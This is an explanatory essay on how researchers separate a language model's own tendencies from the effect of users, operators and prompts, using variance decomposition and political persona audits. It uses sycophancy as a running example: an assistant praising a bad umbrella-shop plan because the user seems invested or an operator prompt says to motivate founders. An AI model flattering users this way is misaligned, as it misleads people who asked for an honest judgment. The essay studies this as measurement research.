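# Measuring How Much a Model's Behavior Reflects Its User and How Much Its Own Dispositions

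## What counts as the user's doing and what counts as the model's

A large language model is a program that continues text, and a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer people. An assistant's replies depend both on the text it receives and on tendencies it acquired in training. Researchers who study flattery, refusals, political slant or the encouragement of delusions in these systems therefore have to work out how much of the behavior comes from what the user typed and how much the model would have shown with nearly anyone. Several kinds of experiment try to measure this, and they all depend on distinctions that people tend to blur when they talk about "what the AI did."

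Suppose a person asks an assistant to assess a bad business plan, such as a shop that rents out umbrellas in a town where it hardly ever rains. The assistant calls the plan original and promising. Nobody can tell why from that conversation alone, because at least four different causes would produce the same reply.

The assistant may praise every plan, giving the same warm answer whether the author is cautious, bored or taking a large financial risk. Its replies would then be warmer than its competitors' when averaged over many plans and authors. The gap that remains after this averaging is a *baseline difference* between the models.

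A model may praise a plan because the user sounds invested in it. In that case, the praise disappears if the user's message no longer mentions the savings they have already spent on the plan. A model's *responsiveness* is how far, and in which direction, its behavior changes when the user or an instruction changes. Sycophancy is one kind of responsiveness, in which the answer shifts toward what the user seems to want even though the plan is the same.

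Someone may also have told the assistant to praise. Such an instruction is the most direct form of *steering*, which means changing a model's behavior through its input, without retraining it. The praise may also be due to chance. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Perhaps one in ten replies to this exact message is glowing, and this author happened to get one.

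These cases are easy to confuse, as a hypothetical example shows. Two models' replies to the umbrella plan are scored for warmth from 0 to 10. Model A's reply scores 8 whether the author sounds invested or detached. Model B's scores 8 for the invested author and 4 for the detached one, so the invested author sees no difference between the models. Averaged over both authors, Model A scores 8 and Model B scores 6, a baseline difference of 2 points. The author's tone changes Model A's score by 0 points and Model B's by 4. If each score comes from a single reply, though, Model B's 4-point drop could be chance.

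A model's *default behavior* is what it does when no instruction or user cue pushes it in a particular direction. Observing it may not settle what is the user's doing and what is the model's, because a perfectly neutral condition may not exist. Even a plan pasted in without comment comes from somebody who wanted something.

### What the model receives, and from whom

A chat model works from a single long text, which the software assembles again for every reply because the model keeps nothing from one reply to the next. The text usually begins with a *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions. Notes from earlier conversations may follow, if the product stores them. Then come the earlier turns of the current conversation and the newest message, with markers showing which role each part belongs to.

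The cue that the umbrella author is invested may therefore come from today's message, from a stored note that the author left a job in March to start a company, or even from the assistant's own earlier replies. If the assistant admired the shop's name five turns ago, that admiration is now part of the input, so "what the user provided" includes text that the model wrote.

What the model does with this input depends on its training. Developers first train a model to predict text, after which it can continue a savage review about as well as a kind one. *Post-training*, typically through example conversations and scores that reward some replies over others, then gives the model an *assistant persona*, the helpful character it presents by default. Post-training also shapes how the model treats instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), on the company's public document about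 how its models should behave, describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply. In an earlier post, OpenAI explained that this framework prioritizes user and developer control within set boundaries, and that further principles set default behaviors. So even when a user commands the model to give praise, the praise partly reflects the model, because its developer trained it to obey such commands.

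It also matters who gave the instruction. The *operator* is the company or developer that builds a product on a model, and it usually writes the system prompt, which most users never see. Suppose the umbrella author uses a coaching app whose system prompt says "keep founders motivated". The author asks for an honest opinion and gets praise. The author didn't ask for praise, and the same model might not have given it without the operator's instruction. Many steering studies change the system prompt, so they primarily measure operators' influence. Whether an ordinary user could produce the same change by typing in the chat window has to be tested separately. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but that promise doesn't cover the coaching app, which someone else operates.

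Text can also steer a model without anyone intending it to. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, mildly emotional stories before unrelated moral questions. An unpleasant story might describe a foul smell. Two of their three tests put the story in the system prompt. One of these asked whether everyday actions were wrong, and unpleasant stories raised the probability that Qwen3-4B, a small model, would answer "It's wrong" by more than 20% on average. Nobody had asked for a harsher verdict, and a study that changed only the user's message would miss the cause. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, showed no statistically significant shift in either system-prompt test. The third test put the story directly before a choice between two actions. After an unpleasant story, the small model Llama-3.2-3B was on average over 30% less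 likely to choose the rule-following action, even when the right choice was obvious. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered that probability, so part of the effect in this model was probably a reaction to extra text of any kind.

### Why a disposition has conditions in it

A model's *disposition* is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and those conditions can include the user. Similarly, solubility is a property of sugar even when the sugar is dry, because being soluble means that it would dissolve if someone added water.

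The praise given to the invested author depends on both the user and the model. It would disappear if the author were detached or if the model ignored the author's tone, so asking which of the two caused it is a poor question. A model that mirrors every user's mood has no fixed mood of its own, but its disposition to mirror is as stable as another model's constant cheerfulness. A transcript full of the user's enthusiasm therefore does not show that the model contributed little. It is more useful to ask which changes in the user alter the behavior, by how much, and whether other models react in the same way.

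Psychologists faced the same difficulty with people. According to W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate*, they disagreed for more than two decades over whether a person's traits or the immediate situation does more to determine behavior. The evidence for the situation came from correlations between how people behave in one setting and how they behave in another. If talkativeness is a trait, for example, the most talkative guest at a party should also be among the most talkative people in a seminar. Fleeson's *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004) reports that Walter Mischel's 1968 review of such comparisons found correlations no higher than about .3 to .4, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

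Fleeson had people carry handheld devices for a few weeks and rate, several times a day, how extraverted or conscientious they were being at that moment. The typical person's ratings varied more from one occasion to the next than people's averages differed from each other. Yet people's averages from one week correlated with their averages from another at around .9. Fleeson concluded that the situationists had been right about momentary behavior and the trait theorists about long-run trends.

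The two findings are mathematically consistent. By the Spearman–Brown formula, if single situations correlate at *r*, then averages over *k* situations correlate at *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). If *r* is .3 and *k* is 20, the averages correlate at about .9. An assistant's average warmth over many plans can therefore be reliable and still poorly predict its warmth in any single reply, such as its reply to the umbrella plan.

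Averaging also discards information about how a person's behavior varies between situations. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argued that this variation is partly a signature of the person, a set of stable rules of the form "if A, then X; if B, then Y". Their data came from a summer camp, where observers followed children aged 7 to 13 for six weeks, for an average of 167 hours per child. The observers recorded behavior in five situations: a peer teased the child or made a friendly approach, or an adult praised, warned or punished the child. The researchers scored each child against the norm for each situation, to remove the effect of some situations provoking nearly everybody and leave only how each child differed from the rest.

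One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others after an adult's warning, but less aggressive than the others when a peer was friendly. Another was most aggressive when a peer approached in a friendly way. To test whether such profiles were stable, the researchers computed each one twice, from separate sets of occasions, and correlated the results. The mean correlation was .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for prosocial talk. All of these would be near zero if departures from the norm were only noise. Still, none is high, and most of the pattern for prosocial talk did not repeat.

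An assistant that praises invested authors and criticizes detached ones has this kind of profile. *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) applies the same idea to a language model. It treats a trait as a tendency that takes different forms in different settings, so agreeableness may appear as reassurance in one setting and as a cooperative compromise in another.

### The social relations model

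The situations at the camp were types of event. In a chat, the situation is largely another party, and psychologists have a tool for that case. The *social relations model* splits what one person does toward another into components. Locke (2016), in *Social Relations Model*, explains it with a team in which A trusts B. A may trust everyone, everyone may trust B, or A may trust B beyond what either tendency would predict. Applied to the assistant and the umbrella author, the components look like this:

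| Component | Between two people | Between an assistant and an author |
|---|---|---|
| Actor effect | A trusts most people | The assistant praises most authors |
| Partner effect | Most people trust B | Most assistants praise this author |
| Relationship effect | A trusts B in particular | This assistant praises this author more than both averages predict |
| Error | A happened to be in a trusting mood | The random draw came out warm |

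Researchers can't tell which component is responsible for a behavior by observing a single pair. They have to observe each actor with several partners, and each partner with several actors. Back and Kenny (2010), in *The Social Relations Model*, add that researchers need at least two observations of the same pair, because otherwise they can't tell a special relationship from a chance fluctuation.

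In *A Social Relations Variance Partitioning of Dyadic Behavior* (2001), Kenny, Mohr and Levesque applied the method to behavior in seven studies of people. They found moderate consistency in how a person behaves across partners, little or no evidence that people draw the same behavior from everyone they meet, and preliminary evidence that people respond uniquely to particular partners. Back and Kenny give typical shares of the total variation in behavior: 31% for the actor, 2% for the partner, and 67% for relationship and error together. How much of that 67% is due to the relationship is unknown.

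Later work on narrower behaviors has separated the two. In *One-size-fits-all or friend-specific?*, a study of support among friends, the relationship accounted for 34–62% of the variation, depending on the type of support, and the giver's general habits for 13–22%. The receiver mattered only for emotional and informational support, accounting for 10% of the variation in each. *Disentangling the Sources of Mimicry* observed 139 people in repeated pairings. Most mimicry was specific to the pair, but people also differed substantially in their stable, general tendency to mimic others, and those with a stronger tendency were more popular.

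### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The same design logic applies to assistants. To separate a model's habits from an author's influence, researchers need several models, several authors and repeated replies. Models are otherwise far easier to study than people, though harder in a few respects.

Researchers can run a model repeatedly from the same starting point, but they cannot do this with two people, who remember their first conversation. A researcher can give a thousand fresh copies of a model the umbrella plan and count how many praise it, which directly measures how much the response varies by chance. The researcher can then change one sentence about the author's savings and count again. Human studies have no method this clean, and their results reflect that. *Personality and Social Relationships* (Back, Branje and colleagues, 2023) reports that the relationship is generally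 the largest source of variation in people's evaluations of one another, and also the least understood, because personality measures seldom predict it. With a model, an experimenter can search for the responsible cue by editing the input piece by piece.

The reset requires clearing any stored memory, and it does not reset the user. If the assistant's second reply changes on a rerun, the user's third message no longer fits, because the user wrote it in answer to the old reply.

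The actor is also harder to identify than in studies of people, because a person is a single unit, while the coaching app combines a model, a system prompt and perhaps a memory. The app may praise everyone even if the bare model does not, so a study of apps and a study of models could correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same umbrella plan.

Assistants also resemble one another because they learned from overlapping text through similar methods. Suppose every assistant gave invested authors the same amount of extra praise. A study that crossed assistants with authors would record this as a partner effect, or variation due to the user, even though every assistant had a disposition to flatter that retraining could remove. A large share for the user therefore does not rule out a disposition in the models. Comparing the models with each other will not reveal a tendency they all share,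 so an experimenter has to change the author's cue and measure how much each model's response changes.

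## Experiments that cross several models with several instructions

To measure baseline differences and responsiveness in the same experiment, researchers give every model in a group the same set of instructions and score the replies. Statisticians call this a crossed design. The analysis treats each score as a sum of five terms:

score = overall mean + model effect + instruction effect + interaction + noise

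The overall mean is the average of all the scores. A model's effect is its average score over all the instructions minus the overall mean, so the difference between two models' effects equals their baseline difference. An instruction's effect is its average score over all the models minus the overall mean. The interaction is the part of a model's behavior under a particular instruction that the overall mean and these two effects don't predict. Noise is the chance variation from one reply to the next. The last four terms match the actor, partner, relationship and error components of the social relations model, with instructions in place of partners.

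An experimenter who runs each combination only once cannot separate interaction from noise. Suppose the overall mean is 50, the model's effect is +5 and the instruction's effect is +10. These add up to a predicted score of 65, but the reply scores 72. If the experimenter runs the same combination twenty more times and the average stays near 72, the extra 7 points are probably this model's reaction to this instruction. If the average falls to about 65, the extra points were noise.

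The same logic applies to a whole experiment. The spread of scores within each combination estimates the variance of the noise. With *n* runs per combination, noise adds 1/*n* of that variance to the variation among the averages. The experimenter subtracts this amount from the leftover variation among the averages, and the rest is interaction.

Researchers can skip the repeated runs when a model's internal probabilities are available. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave a political questionnaire to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. They used the probability that a model assigned to each answer option to compute the expected score and the variance due to chance.

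### What a variance share measures

Researchers usually summarize a crossed experiment with *variance shares*. The variance due to a term is the average of its squared effects, and its share is that variance divided by the total variance. Papers often write the share as η² (eta squared). A share is easy to misread because it depends on how widely the experimenter varied everything else.

Suppose Models A and B average 60 and 40 on some scale. One experimenter tests them with three rewordings of a question, and another tests them with three persona prompts, which tell the model to answer as a certain kind of person. For simplicity, both models react identically and there is no noise.

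| | Three rewordings | Three personas |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in both models' scores | −2, 0, +2 | −40, 0, +40 |
| Model A's scores | 58, 60, 62 | 20, 60, 100 |
| Model B's scores | 38, 40, 42 | 0, 40, 80 |
| Variance due to the model | 100 | 100 |
| Variance due to the instruction | 2.7 | 1,066.7 |
| Model's share of the total | 97% | 9% |

The model effects are +10 and −10 in both experiments, so the variance due to the model is 100 in both. Switching from Model B to Model A would raise the score by 20 points under each of the six instructions. The model's share of the variance drops from 97% to 9% only because the second experimenter chose instructions that change the scores more.

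Models can also differ greatly in responsiveness even when the interaction accounts for a small share of the variance. Suppose Model A scores 30, 50 and 70 under three personas, and Model B scores 10, 50 and 90. Both average 50, so the model's main effect is zero. The persona averages are 20, 50 and 80, with a variance of 600. Model A differs from those averages by +10, 0 and −10, and Model B by −10, 0 and +10, so the interaction variance is about 66.7, or 10% of the total. Yet Model B is twice as steerable, because each step from one persona to the next moves its score by 40 points, compared with 20 for Model A.

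Even if the two models responded to the personas very differently, the interaction might account for only half of the variance. This would happen if Model A scored 50 under every persona and Model B still scored 10, 50 and 90. The other half would count as the personas' effect, even though they had no effect on Model A's score.

An interaction can also reverse a ranking. In the example with equal averages, Model A scores higher under the first persona and Model B under the third, so a researcher who used only the first persona and one who used only the third would reach opposite conclusions. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), which examines a measurement taken from inside models, explains that when the models' order changes from prompt to prompt, averaging over more prompts fixes the comparison but adding more test items does not.

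### Seven models under twelve political personas

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested seven commercial models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. They wrote 12 personas, covering four political directions (economically left, economically right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian) at three strengths from moderate to radical. Each persona was a text of 70 to 250 words that addressed the model as "you" and replaced the default system prompt. They also included a baseline condition with no persona.

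In every condition, each model answered a 70-item political questionnaire ten times, choosing one of five labels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The team collected 7 × 13 × 70 × 10 = 63,700 answers over two days in May 2026. The questionnaire's scoring rule turns a set of answers into positions from 0 to 100 on four axes. The main analysis uses the economic axis (from market to left) and the society axis (from tradition to progress).

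| Source of variation | Economic axis | Society axis |
|---|---|---|
| Persona or baseline condition | 88.2% | 93.1% |
| Model | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Interaction | 8.4% | 5.1% |
| Remainder | about 1% | about 1% |

The ten repeats make it possible to distinguish the interaction from chance variation. The interaction is three to seven times as large as the model's main effect, so the models differed mainly in how they reacted to the personas and only slightly in their average positions.

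Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the personas' share is high partly because they wrote the personas to span the political range. They argue that the design does not explain the model's low share, because models with rigid guardrails would have scored about the same under every persona, which would have raised it. This argument is half right, since the experiment could have found models that ignored their personas and did not. But all the shares have the same denominator, so personas that move the scores a long way shrink the model's share even when the gaps between models stay the same, as in the example with 97% and 9%.

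A persona share of about 90% also does not mean that the models contributed little, because a crossed design counts the models' shared disposition to comply as the persona's effect. The team measured how far each model's answer to each question shifted from its baseline, then compared the pattern of shifts between models. Under the strongest authoritarian persona, the patterns of two models correlated at .79 on average, and all seven models shifted in the same direction on about three-quarters of the questions. Depending on the persona's direction, the average correlations ranged from .34 to .46 at moderate strength and from .66 to .81 at full strength.

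Models with similar average positions on a political map can also differ greatly in how often they commit to a view. With no persona, Qwen chose the neutral answer 81.6% of the time and Gemini 6.4%.

### Measuring how far a model moves

To compare responsiveness directly, Bućan and colleagues measured how far each persona moved a model's average economic and society scores from their baseline, as a straight-line distance on a two-axis political map. A model's *dispersion* is the mean of this distance over the 12 personas. It ranged from 24.0 points for DeepSeek to 33.3 for Kimi and Qwen. The uncertainty intervals of neighboring models overlap considerably, so the team sorts the models into a higher and a lower group instead of ranking them individually.

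The models differed more in a follow-up with personas that combined two positions, such as economically left and authoritarian. The researchers ran four such personas five times each and plotted every model's average position under each one on a map of economic and government views. The quadrilateral joining a model's four points covered 38.7% of the map for Qwen and 12.8% for Gemini. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini all stayed fairly close to their unsteered positions. An operator who wanted an assistant to argue for an unusual combination of views would notice this difference, even though the models' average positions are nearly the same.

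*Displacement* is how far a model has moved from its own baseline, and *proximity* is how far it still is from the extreme that the persona represents. The strongest right-wing economic persona displaced the models by 52.0 points on average, and the strongest left-wing one by 37.8. Six of the seven models started on the economic left, so they had more room to move right, and displacement alone can make the models seem easier to push in that direction. They ended up closer to the left-wing extreme (7.9 points away) than to the right-wing one (11.5 points away).

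Bućan and colleagues conclude that such asymmetries come from the starting points and not from greater compliance in one direction. This fits the results on the economic axis but fits less well on the government axis, which runs from authority at 0 to liberty at 100. The strongest authoritarian persona moved the average score from about 56 to about 6, or 89% of the way to the end of the scale. The strongest libertarian persona raised it by 29.3 points out of a possible 44, or 67%. The starting point cannot explain that difference, although one persona's text may have been more forceful than the other's.

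Stronger wording did not always move the models further, which the study calls saturation. Five of the seven models scored less far left on the economic axis under the radical left-wing persona than under the intermediate one, and in three the total displacement also shrank. The researchers note that a model that merely mirrored its instructions should have kept moving. Hedging does not explain the pattern, since neutral answers fell from 37.9% at baseline to 1.9% under the radical persona. However, each persona had only one wording, so the radical text may have been less effective. The models were also already close to the left-wing end and had little room to move. The researchers treat the counts as descriptive and leave such explanations open.

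The study tested whether any long system prompt would shift the answers, regardless of its content. A 228-word persona with no political content moved DeepSeek's answers by 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 for the four strongest political personas. The team did not repeat this test on the other six models.

Two restrictions in the design limit how well it separates the user's influence from the model's. The models had to choose a single label for every question, which may exaggerate their steerability because a mixed or hesitant view has to become a definite answer. All the steering also came through the system prompt, which operators usually write. The researchers point out that a product could build a similar profile automatically from a user's history, but they did not test whether a user could move the models as far by talking to them. Measuring how much particular features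 of a persona change a model requires persona studies with finer variations.

### Why another study gave the model more than 90%

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, seem to have found the opposite. They audited 26 models with three political questionnaires and report that model identity explains more than 90% of the variance. That figure comes from a separate group of seven models. They introduced the questions to these models with ten different lead-in sentences, such as "What is your view on the following proposition" and "Give your verdict on the following proposition". The propositions and the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

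In the main results, the model accounts for 90% to 98% of the variance on five axes, and the lead-in accounts for less than 2%. One of the questionnaires, the Political Compass, scores economic views from −10 to +10. The seven models' averages ranged from −6.3 to +3.0, while each model's score varied across lead-ins with a standard deviation of only 0.1 to 0.4 points. The lead-ins are so similar that using different ones is almost like running one prompt repeatedly.

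The choice of models affects the variance too. Grok 4.1 Fast was the only one of the seven on the economic right. Without it, the variance between the models' economic averages would fall by about four-fifths, but the model's share of the variance would still be around 96%, because the lead-ins caused so little variation. A share this close to 100% therefore gives little idea of how far apart the models are.

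Each model answered each questionnaire only once per lead-in, so the experiment cannot separate noise from interaction between model and lead-in. This hardly matters on most axes, where little variance is left over. The appendix includes an exception, the authority axis of the SapplyValues questionnaire, where the model accounts for 73% of the variance and the lead-in for 1%. The other 26% may be chance, or different models may have reacted to different lead-ins.

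Bućan and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to study design, since the other study varied the wording and theirs varied the persona. A rough calculation supports this explanation. Suppose each of their personas had shifted the economic scores one-tenth as far, while the models' average positions and the noise stayed the same. The variance due to personas and interaction would fall to one-hundredth of its size, and the model's share of the variance would rise from 2.5% to about 56%.

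Rewordings and personas also measure different things. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires that prompts treated as a sample of ways to take one measurement all measure the same thing. The ten lead-ins plausibly meet this condition, since each asks for the model's opinion. A prompt that tells the model to be a hardline authoritarian instead asks how such a person would answer. A model that answers as that person would is following the instruction correctly, so its answers are poor evidence of what it would say without that instruction.

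*Stable Personas* (2026) varied both the model and its instructions in an experiment that used models to simulate people. The assigned persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance when the models rated themselves and 89.5% when observers rated them. The choice of model accounted for 0.3% of the variance in self-ratings and 2.6% in observer ratings, and the wording of the prompt for less than 1% in each. These figures and a residual of about 7% add up to nearly 100%, so the breakdown has no separate entry for interaction. Some of the residual could be differences in how the models played their personas.

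Some changes of format do matter, however. Debevc and colleagues sampled 300 configurations per model, varying the language, framing, instructions, answer format and order of the options, among other things. Most models leaned libertarian-left on average, but the instructions, language and answer format considerably influenced a model's position. Testing ten near-identical lead-ins could not have revealed this. Measuring how well behavior holds up under rewording in general requires studies designed for that purpose.

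The shares also depend on which aspect of a reply the researchers score. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) crossed 12 models with ten prompts and sampled each combination many times. For the originality of the ideas, the model accounted for 41% of the variance, the prompt for 36%, the interaction for 12% and chance for 11%. For the number of ideas, the model accounted for 51%, the prompt for only 4% and chance for 34%. A user of these models could get more original ideas by changing the prompt, but this would have had little effect on the number of ideas.

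### Where the interaction ends up

Some studies report only two shares, one for the model and one for the persona. They must then count the interaction in one share or the other, and which one they choose can change the conclusion.

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) combined five models with five personas: neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate. The 25 combinations responded to open-ended scenarios and judged one another's responses. A judge compared two responses against written criteria for kindness, without knowing which combinations had produced them. The method gave each combination one score, with more weight on judgments from combinations that scored well themselves. The paper attributes 79% of the variance in the scores to the persona and 21% to the model, and takes this as a sign that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

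According to the appendix, the researchers averaged each model's five scores and computed the variance of these five averages, which is the 21%. They counted all the variation within each model as the persona's share, so the 79% includes the personas' main effect, the interaction and any error in the scores. If they had instead averaged each persona's scores and counted the variation within each persona as the model's share, that share would have included the interaction. In the example where Model A scores 30, 50 and 70 and Model B scores 10, 50 and 90, the *EigenBench* calculation would attribute 0% to the model and 100% to the persona, while the reversed calculation would attribute 10% to the model and 90% to the persona.

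The 21% is also hard to interpret without the missing term, because the two-way split does not separate the personas' consistent effects from interaction and error. If 25 different scores were assigned at random to five models, five to each, differences between the models' means would account for about 17% of the variance on average. If the personas had large, consistent effects, 21% would be well above chance, because little unexplained variation would be left to create accidental differences between models. It would be unremarkable if most of the other 79% were interaction and error.

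Other researchers are mainly interested in the interaction. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, asked ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to rate words on 14 scales. The scales included how humorous a word is and how strongly people associate it with men or women. Each model rated more than 100,000 words five times on each scale, which produced 74.9 million ratings. The analysis uses the same five-term formula, with words in place of instructions.

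In this design, the interaction is the difference between a model's rating of a particular word and the other models' ratings, after adjusting for how high each model's ratings are in general. For example, one model might rate "engine" as more masculine than the others do, even after this adjustment. These differences accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for ratings of how positive a word is to 34.0% for ratings of its association with gender. Differences between words that were shared across the models accounted for 32.1%. The remaining half or so came from general rating tendencies and noise.

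The five repeats let Kriegmair and Wulff test whether the 16.9% was real. They simulated ratings with no interaction, analyzed them in the same way, and never found a spurious interaction above 0.033%. They also used a model's departures on 13 of the scales to predict its departures on the fourteenth. These predictions explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance as predictions based on other models' departures. The pattern is therefore characteristic of the individual model, like the behavioral profiles of the children at the summer camp. But the experiment didn't vary users or personas, so it doesn't show whether the pattern would persist when someone steers the model.

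### What a representative sample of users would require

A variance share depends on which models and prompts the researchers chose. The 88% and the 90% are both correct for their own experiments, but neither estimates how much the behavior of assistants in daily use depends on their users. Estimating that would require prompts that reflect what users actually write, in the same proportions.

These proportions can matter as much as the range. When the three personas that moved both models by −40, 0 and +40 were weighted equally, the model's share was 9%. If instead 98% of users resembled the middle persona and 1% resembled each of the others, the variance due to the user would fall from 1,066.7 to 32, and the model's share would rise to 76%, even though the models and personas had not changed.

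A researcher would first have to define the population, for example the adults who used a certain product in a certain month. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) similarly treats its three families of prompts as a sample from a wider set of commonly used strategies. Three is a small sample, but naming the wider set lets others dispute whether the prompts represent it. A sample of users would need to include several messages from each person and several people making similar requests. Otherwise, an effect of the topic could be mistaken for an effect of the user.

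Every model would have to receive the same messages, along with the system prompts and stored notes that accompanied them. Comparing the ordinary customers of two products would not be enough, because different people may choose different products. The design works best for opening messages, since a user's later messages respond to what one particular model wrote. Each combination would also need repeated runs. Sampling more users does not average out the effects of some choices, such as the scoring method or the amount of randomness in the replies. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* recommends averaging over different versions of these choices, or else reporting separately how much the result depends on them.

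The number of models and situations also limits precision. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyzed five models on four safety tests, with four kinds of software organizing the models' work. The interaction between model and test accounted for about 59% of the random variance, so a model's standing on one test was a poor predictor of its standing on another. The study also estimated how well the models' overall standing would carry over to other tests and software. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Even with 12 tests and eight kinds of software, the projected value was only 0.51.

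A representative sample would also contain few of the users who matter most for some harms. In the example with 1% at each extreme, the user's share is only 24%, but replies to the people at the extremes still differ by 40 points from replies to everyone else. A researcher studying how models encourage delusions would have to recruit such users deliberately, or write prompts like theirs, and report the change in points for them separately from any population-wide average.

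## How far and how deeply persona prompts change a model

Bućan and colleagues combined many features in each political persona, so their results don't show which features changed the models' answers. Matched prompts can isolate the effect of one feature because they ask the same question and describe the same person except for that feature. If the answers differ systematically, the feature caused the difference.

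Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measure such differences in log odds. For a question with possible answers A and B, to which a model assigns the probabilities *p*(A) and *p*(B), the formula is:

persona effect = ln[*p*(A) / *p*(B)] under one attribute value − ln[*p*(A) / *p*(B)] under the other

Suppose a model is asked whether a person should open the umbrella shop or keep a salaried job. When the prompt describes someone who likes risk, the model gives the shop a probability of 80%, and when it describes someone who avoids risk, 50%. The odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the effect in log-odds is ln 4 − ln 1, or about 1.39. On a question where the model started at 90%, an effect of the same size would raise the probability only to about 97%. The odds quadruple in both cases, so the log-odds scale keeps an attribute from looking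 weak just because the model was already nearly certain.

### Persona effects before and after training

Zhou and colleagues measured how 57 attributes, including demographics, values and daily habits, affected models' answers to questions about opinions, decisions and social judgments. They tested seven pairs of small open models, each consisting of a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and its post-trained version.

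After training, the average persona effect was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its earlier size, depending on the pair. Effects also changed unevenly within a model. In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training amplified the effects in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but the effect of stating a person's gender shrank for all three types of question.

To test whether these changes followed a pattern, the researchers fitted two rules on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones. One rule multiplied all of a base model's persona effects by the same number. The other used a separate multiplier, or *gain*, for each combination of attribute and question type. Separate gains predicted the new answers better in six of the seven pairs, but the advantage was significant under the strictest statistical test only in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. The advantage was also modest, with the typical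 prediction error in OLMo-3 falling from 1.054 to 1.010 log odds.

Gains learned from one pair of models transferred poorly to another. Even after the researchers adjusted the gains' overall strength to suit the new pair, they predicted worse than a single multiplier fitted to that pair in 40 of 42 transfers. Adding a second adjustable number removed the significant losses but brought no significant benefit. When the researchers reworded the prompts, gains re-estimated under the new wording predicted better than the old ones in all six pairs tested. Changing only the worked examples or the country in the prompt often hurt predictions less.

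The models still had a good deal in common. When the researchers predicted one model's persona effects directly from another's, the predictions typically accounted for 47% of the effects' squared size. The detailed pattern of changes from training did not carry over between models.

The effect of a trait also depends on the rest of the prompt. When the team placed a single trait in a long personal profile, its effect on base models was only 2–10% of its effect when it appeared alone. The exact percentages are uncertain because the remaining effects were small enough for numerical rounding to matter. Still, a test with a one-line persona may greatly overstate how much the same trait would matter among dozens of stored notes about a user.

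A model can also react strongly to a persona and still portray it inaccurately. In a separate comparison with US surveys, the models got the direction of differences between human groups right only 57–70% of the time, while two halves of the human sample agreed with each other 95% of the time.

### Steerability indices and side effects

Matched prompts compare one persona with another. A *steerability index* compares a model under instruction with its own default behavior. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, introduced a version that many later discussions build on. They put one or more principles in the system prompt, such as a statement about the importance of being organized. They then asked the model whether it would say various other statements that expressed the same trait or its opposite. The answers produce a distribution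 of scores between 0 (the trait is absent) and 1 (it is always present), and the index is:

index = (distance from the target extreme before steering − distance after steering) / distance between the two extremes

If a model's average agreeableness is 0.9 by default and steering raises it to 1, the index is about 0.1. If steering in the other direction lowers it to 0.4, the index for that direction is about 0.5. Yet the upward instruction moved the score as far as it could go, while the downward one moved it only a little over half the possible distance. As with displacement in the political audit, the index can be interpreted only alongside the model's starting point.

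In the six models tested, adding principles usually increased the effect until it leveled off. A single principle moved Llama 3 8B by an average of 0.22 toward a trait and 0.56 away from it. The starting point explains part of this asymmetry. On a 0-to-1 scale, a score that falls by 0.56 must start at 0.56 or higher, so it could rise by at most 0.44. Miehling and colleagues concluded that prompts can change models' baseline personas, but that these personas resist change along some dimensions.

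An index for one trait does not measure what else the instruction changed. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) measured several qualities of a text at once, such as its formality and reading difficulty. Every model tested had severe side effects, meaning unrequested changes, and more elaborate prompts helped only slightly.

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, found similar side effects in simulated people. In one test, the prompt described a user who either liked or disliked risk, and the model chose between a bright orange phone case and a gray one for the user. Changing the user's attitude to risk also changed the choice of color. This is reasonable if the prompt doesn't mention color, since the model has to guess. The researchers therefore added prompts specifying a color preference and prompts specifying that the user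 had none.

In tests of five open models on 477 scenarios, the unrelated choice shifted by more than 15 percentage points in at most 3.6% of scenarios when the user's preference was stated. With an explicit statement that the user had no preference, it shifted that much in 37.7% to 76.3% of scenarios, depending on the model. The models could correctly report that the user had no preference, and their risk choices still responded to the persona as intended.

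The association between boldness and bright colors was not in the prompt, so it must have come from the model. It can distort experiments that are not about color. When Ren and colleagues put color labels on two investment funds' brochures, the estimated effect of a person's attitude to risk changed by 25.5 percentage points. An experimenter who attributed the whole shift to the persona would count some of the model's own associations as the user's influence.

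### Personas whose traits rarely go together

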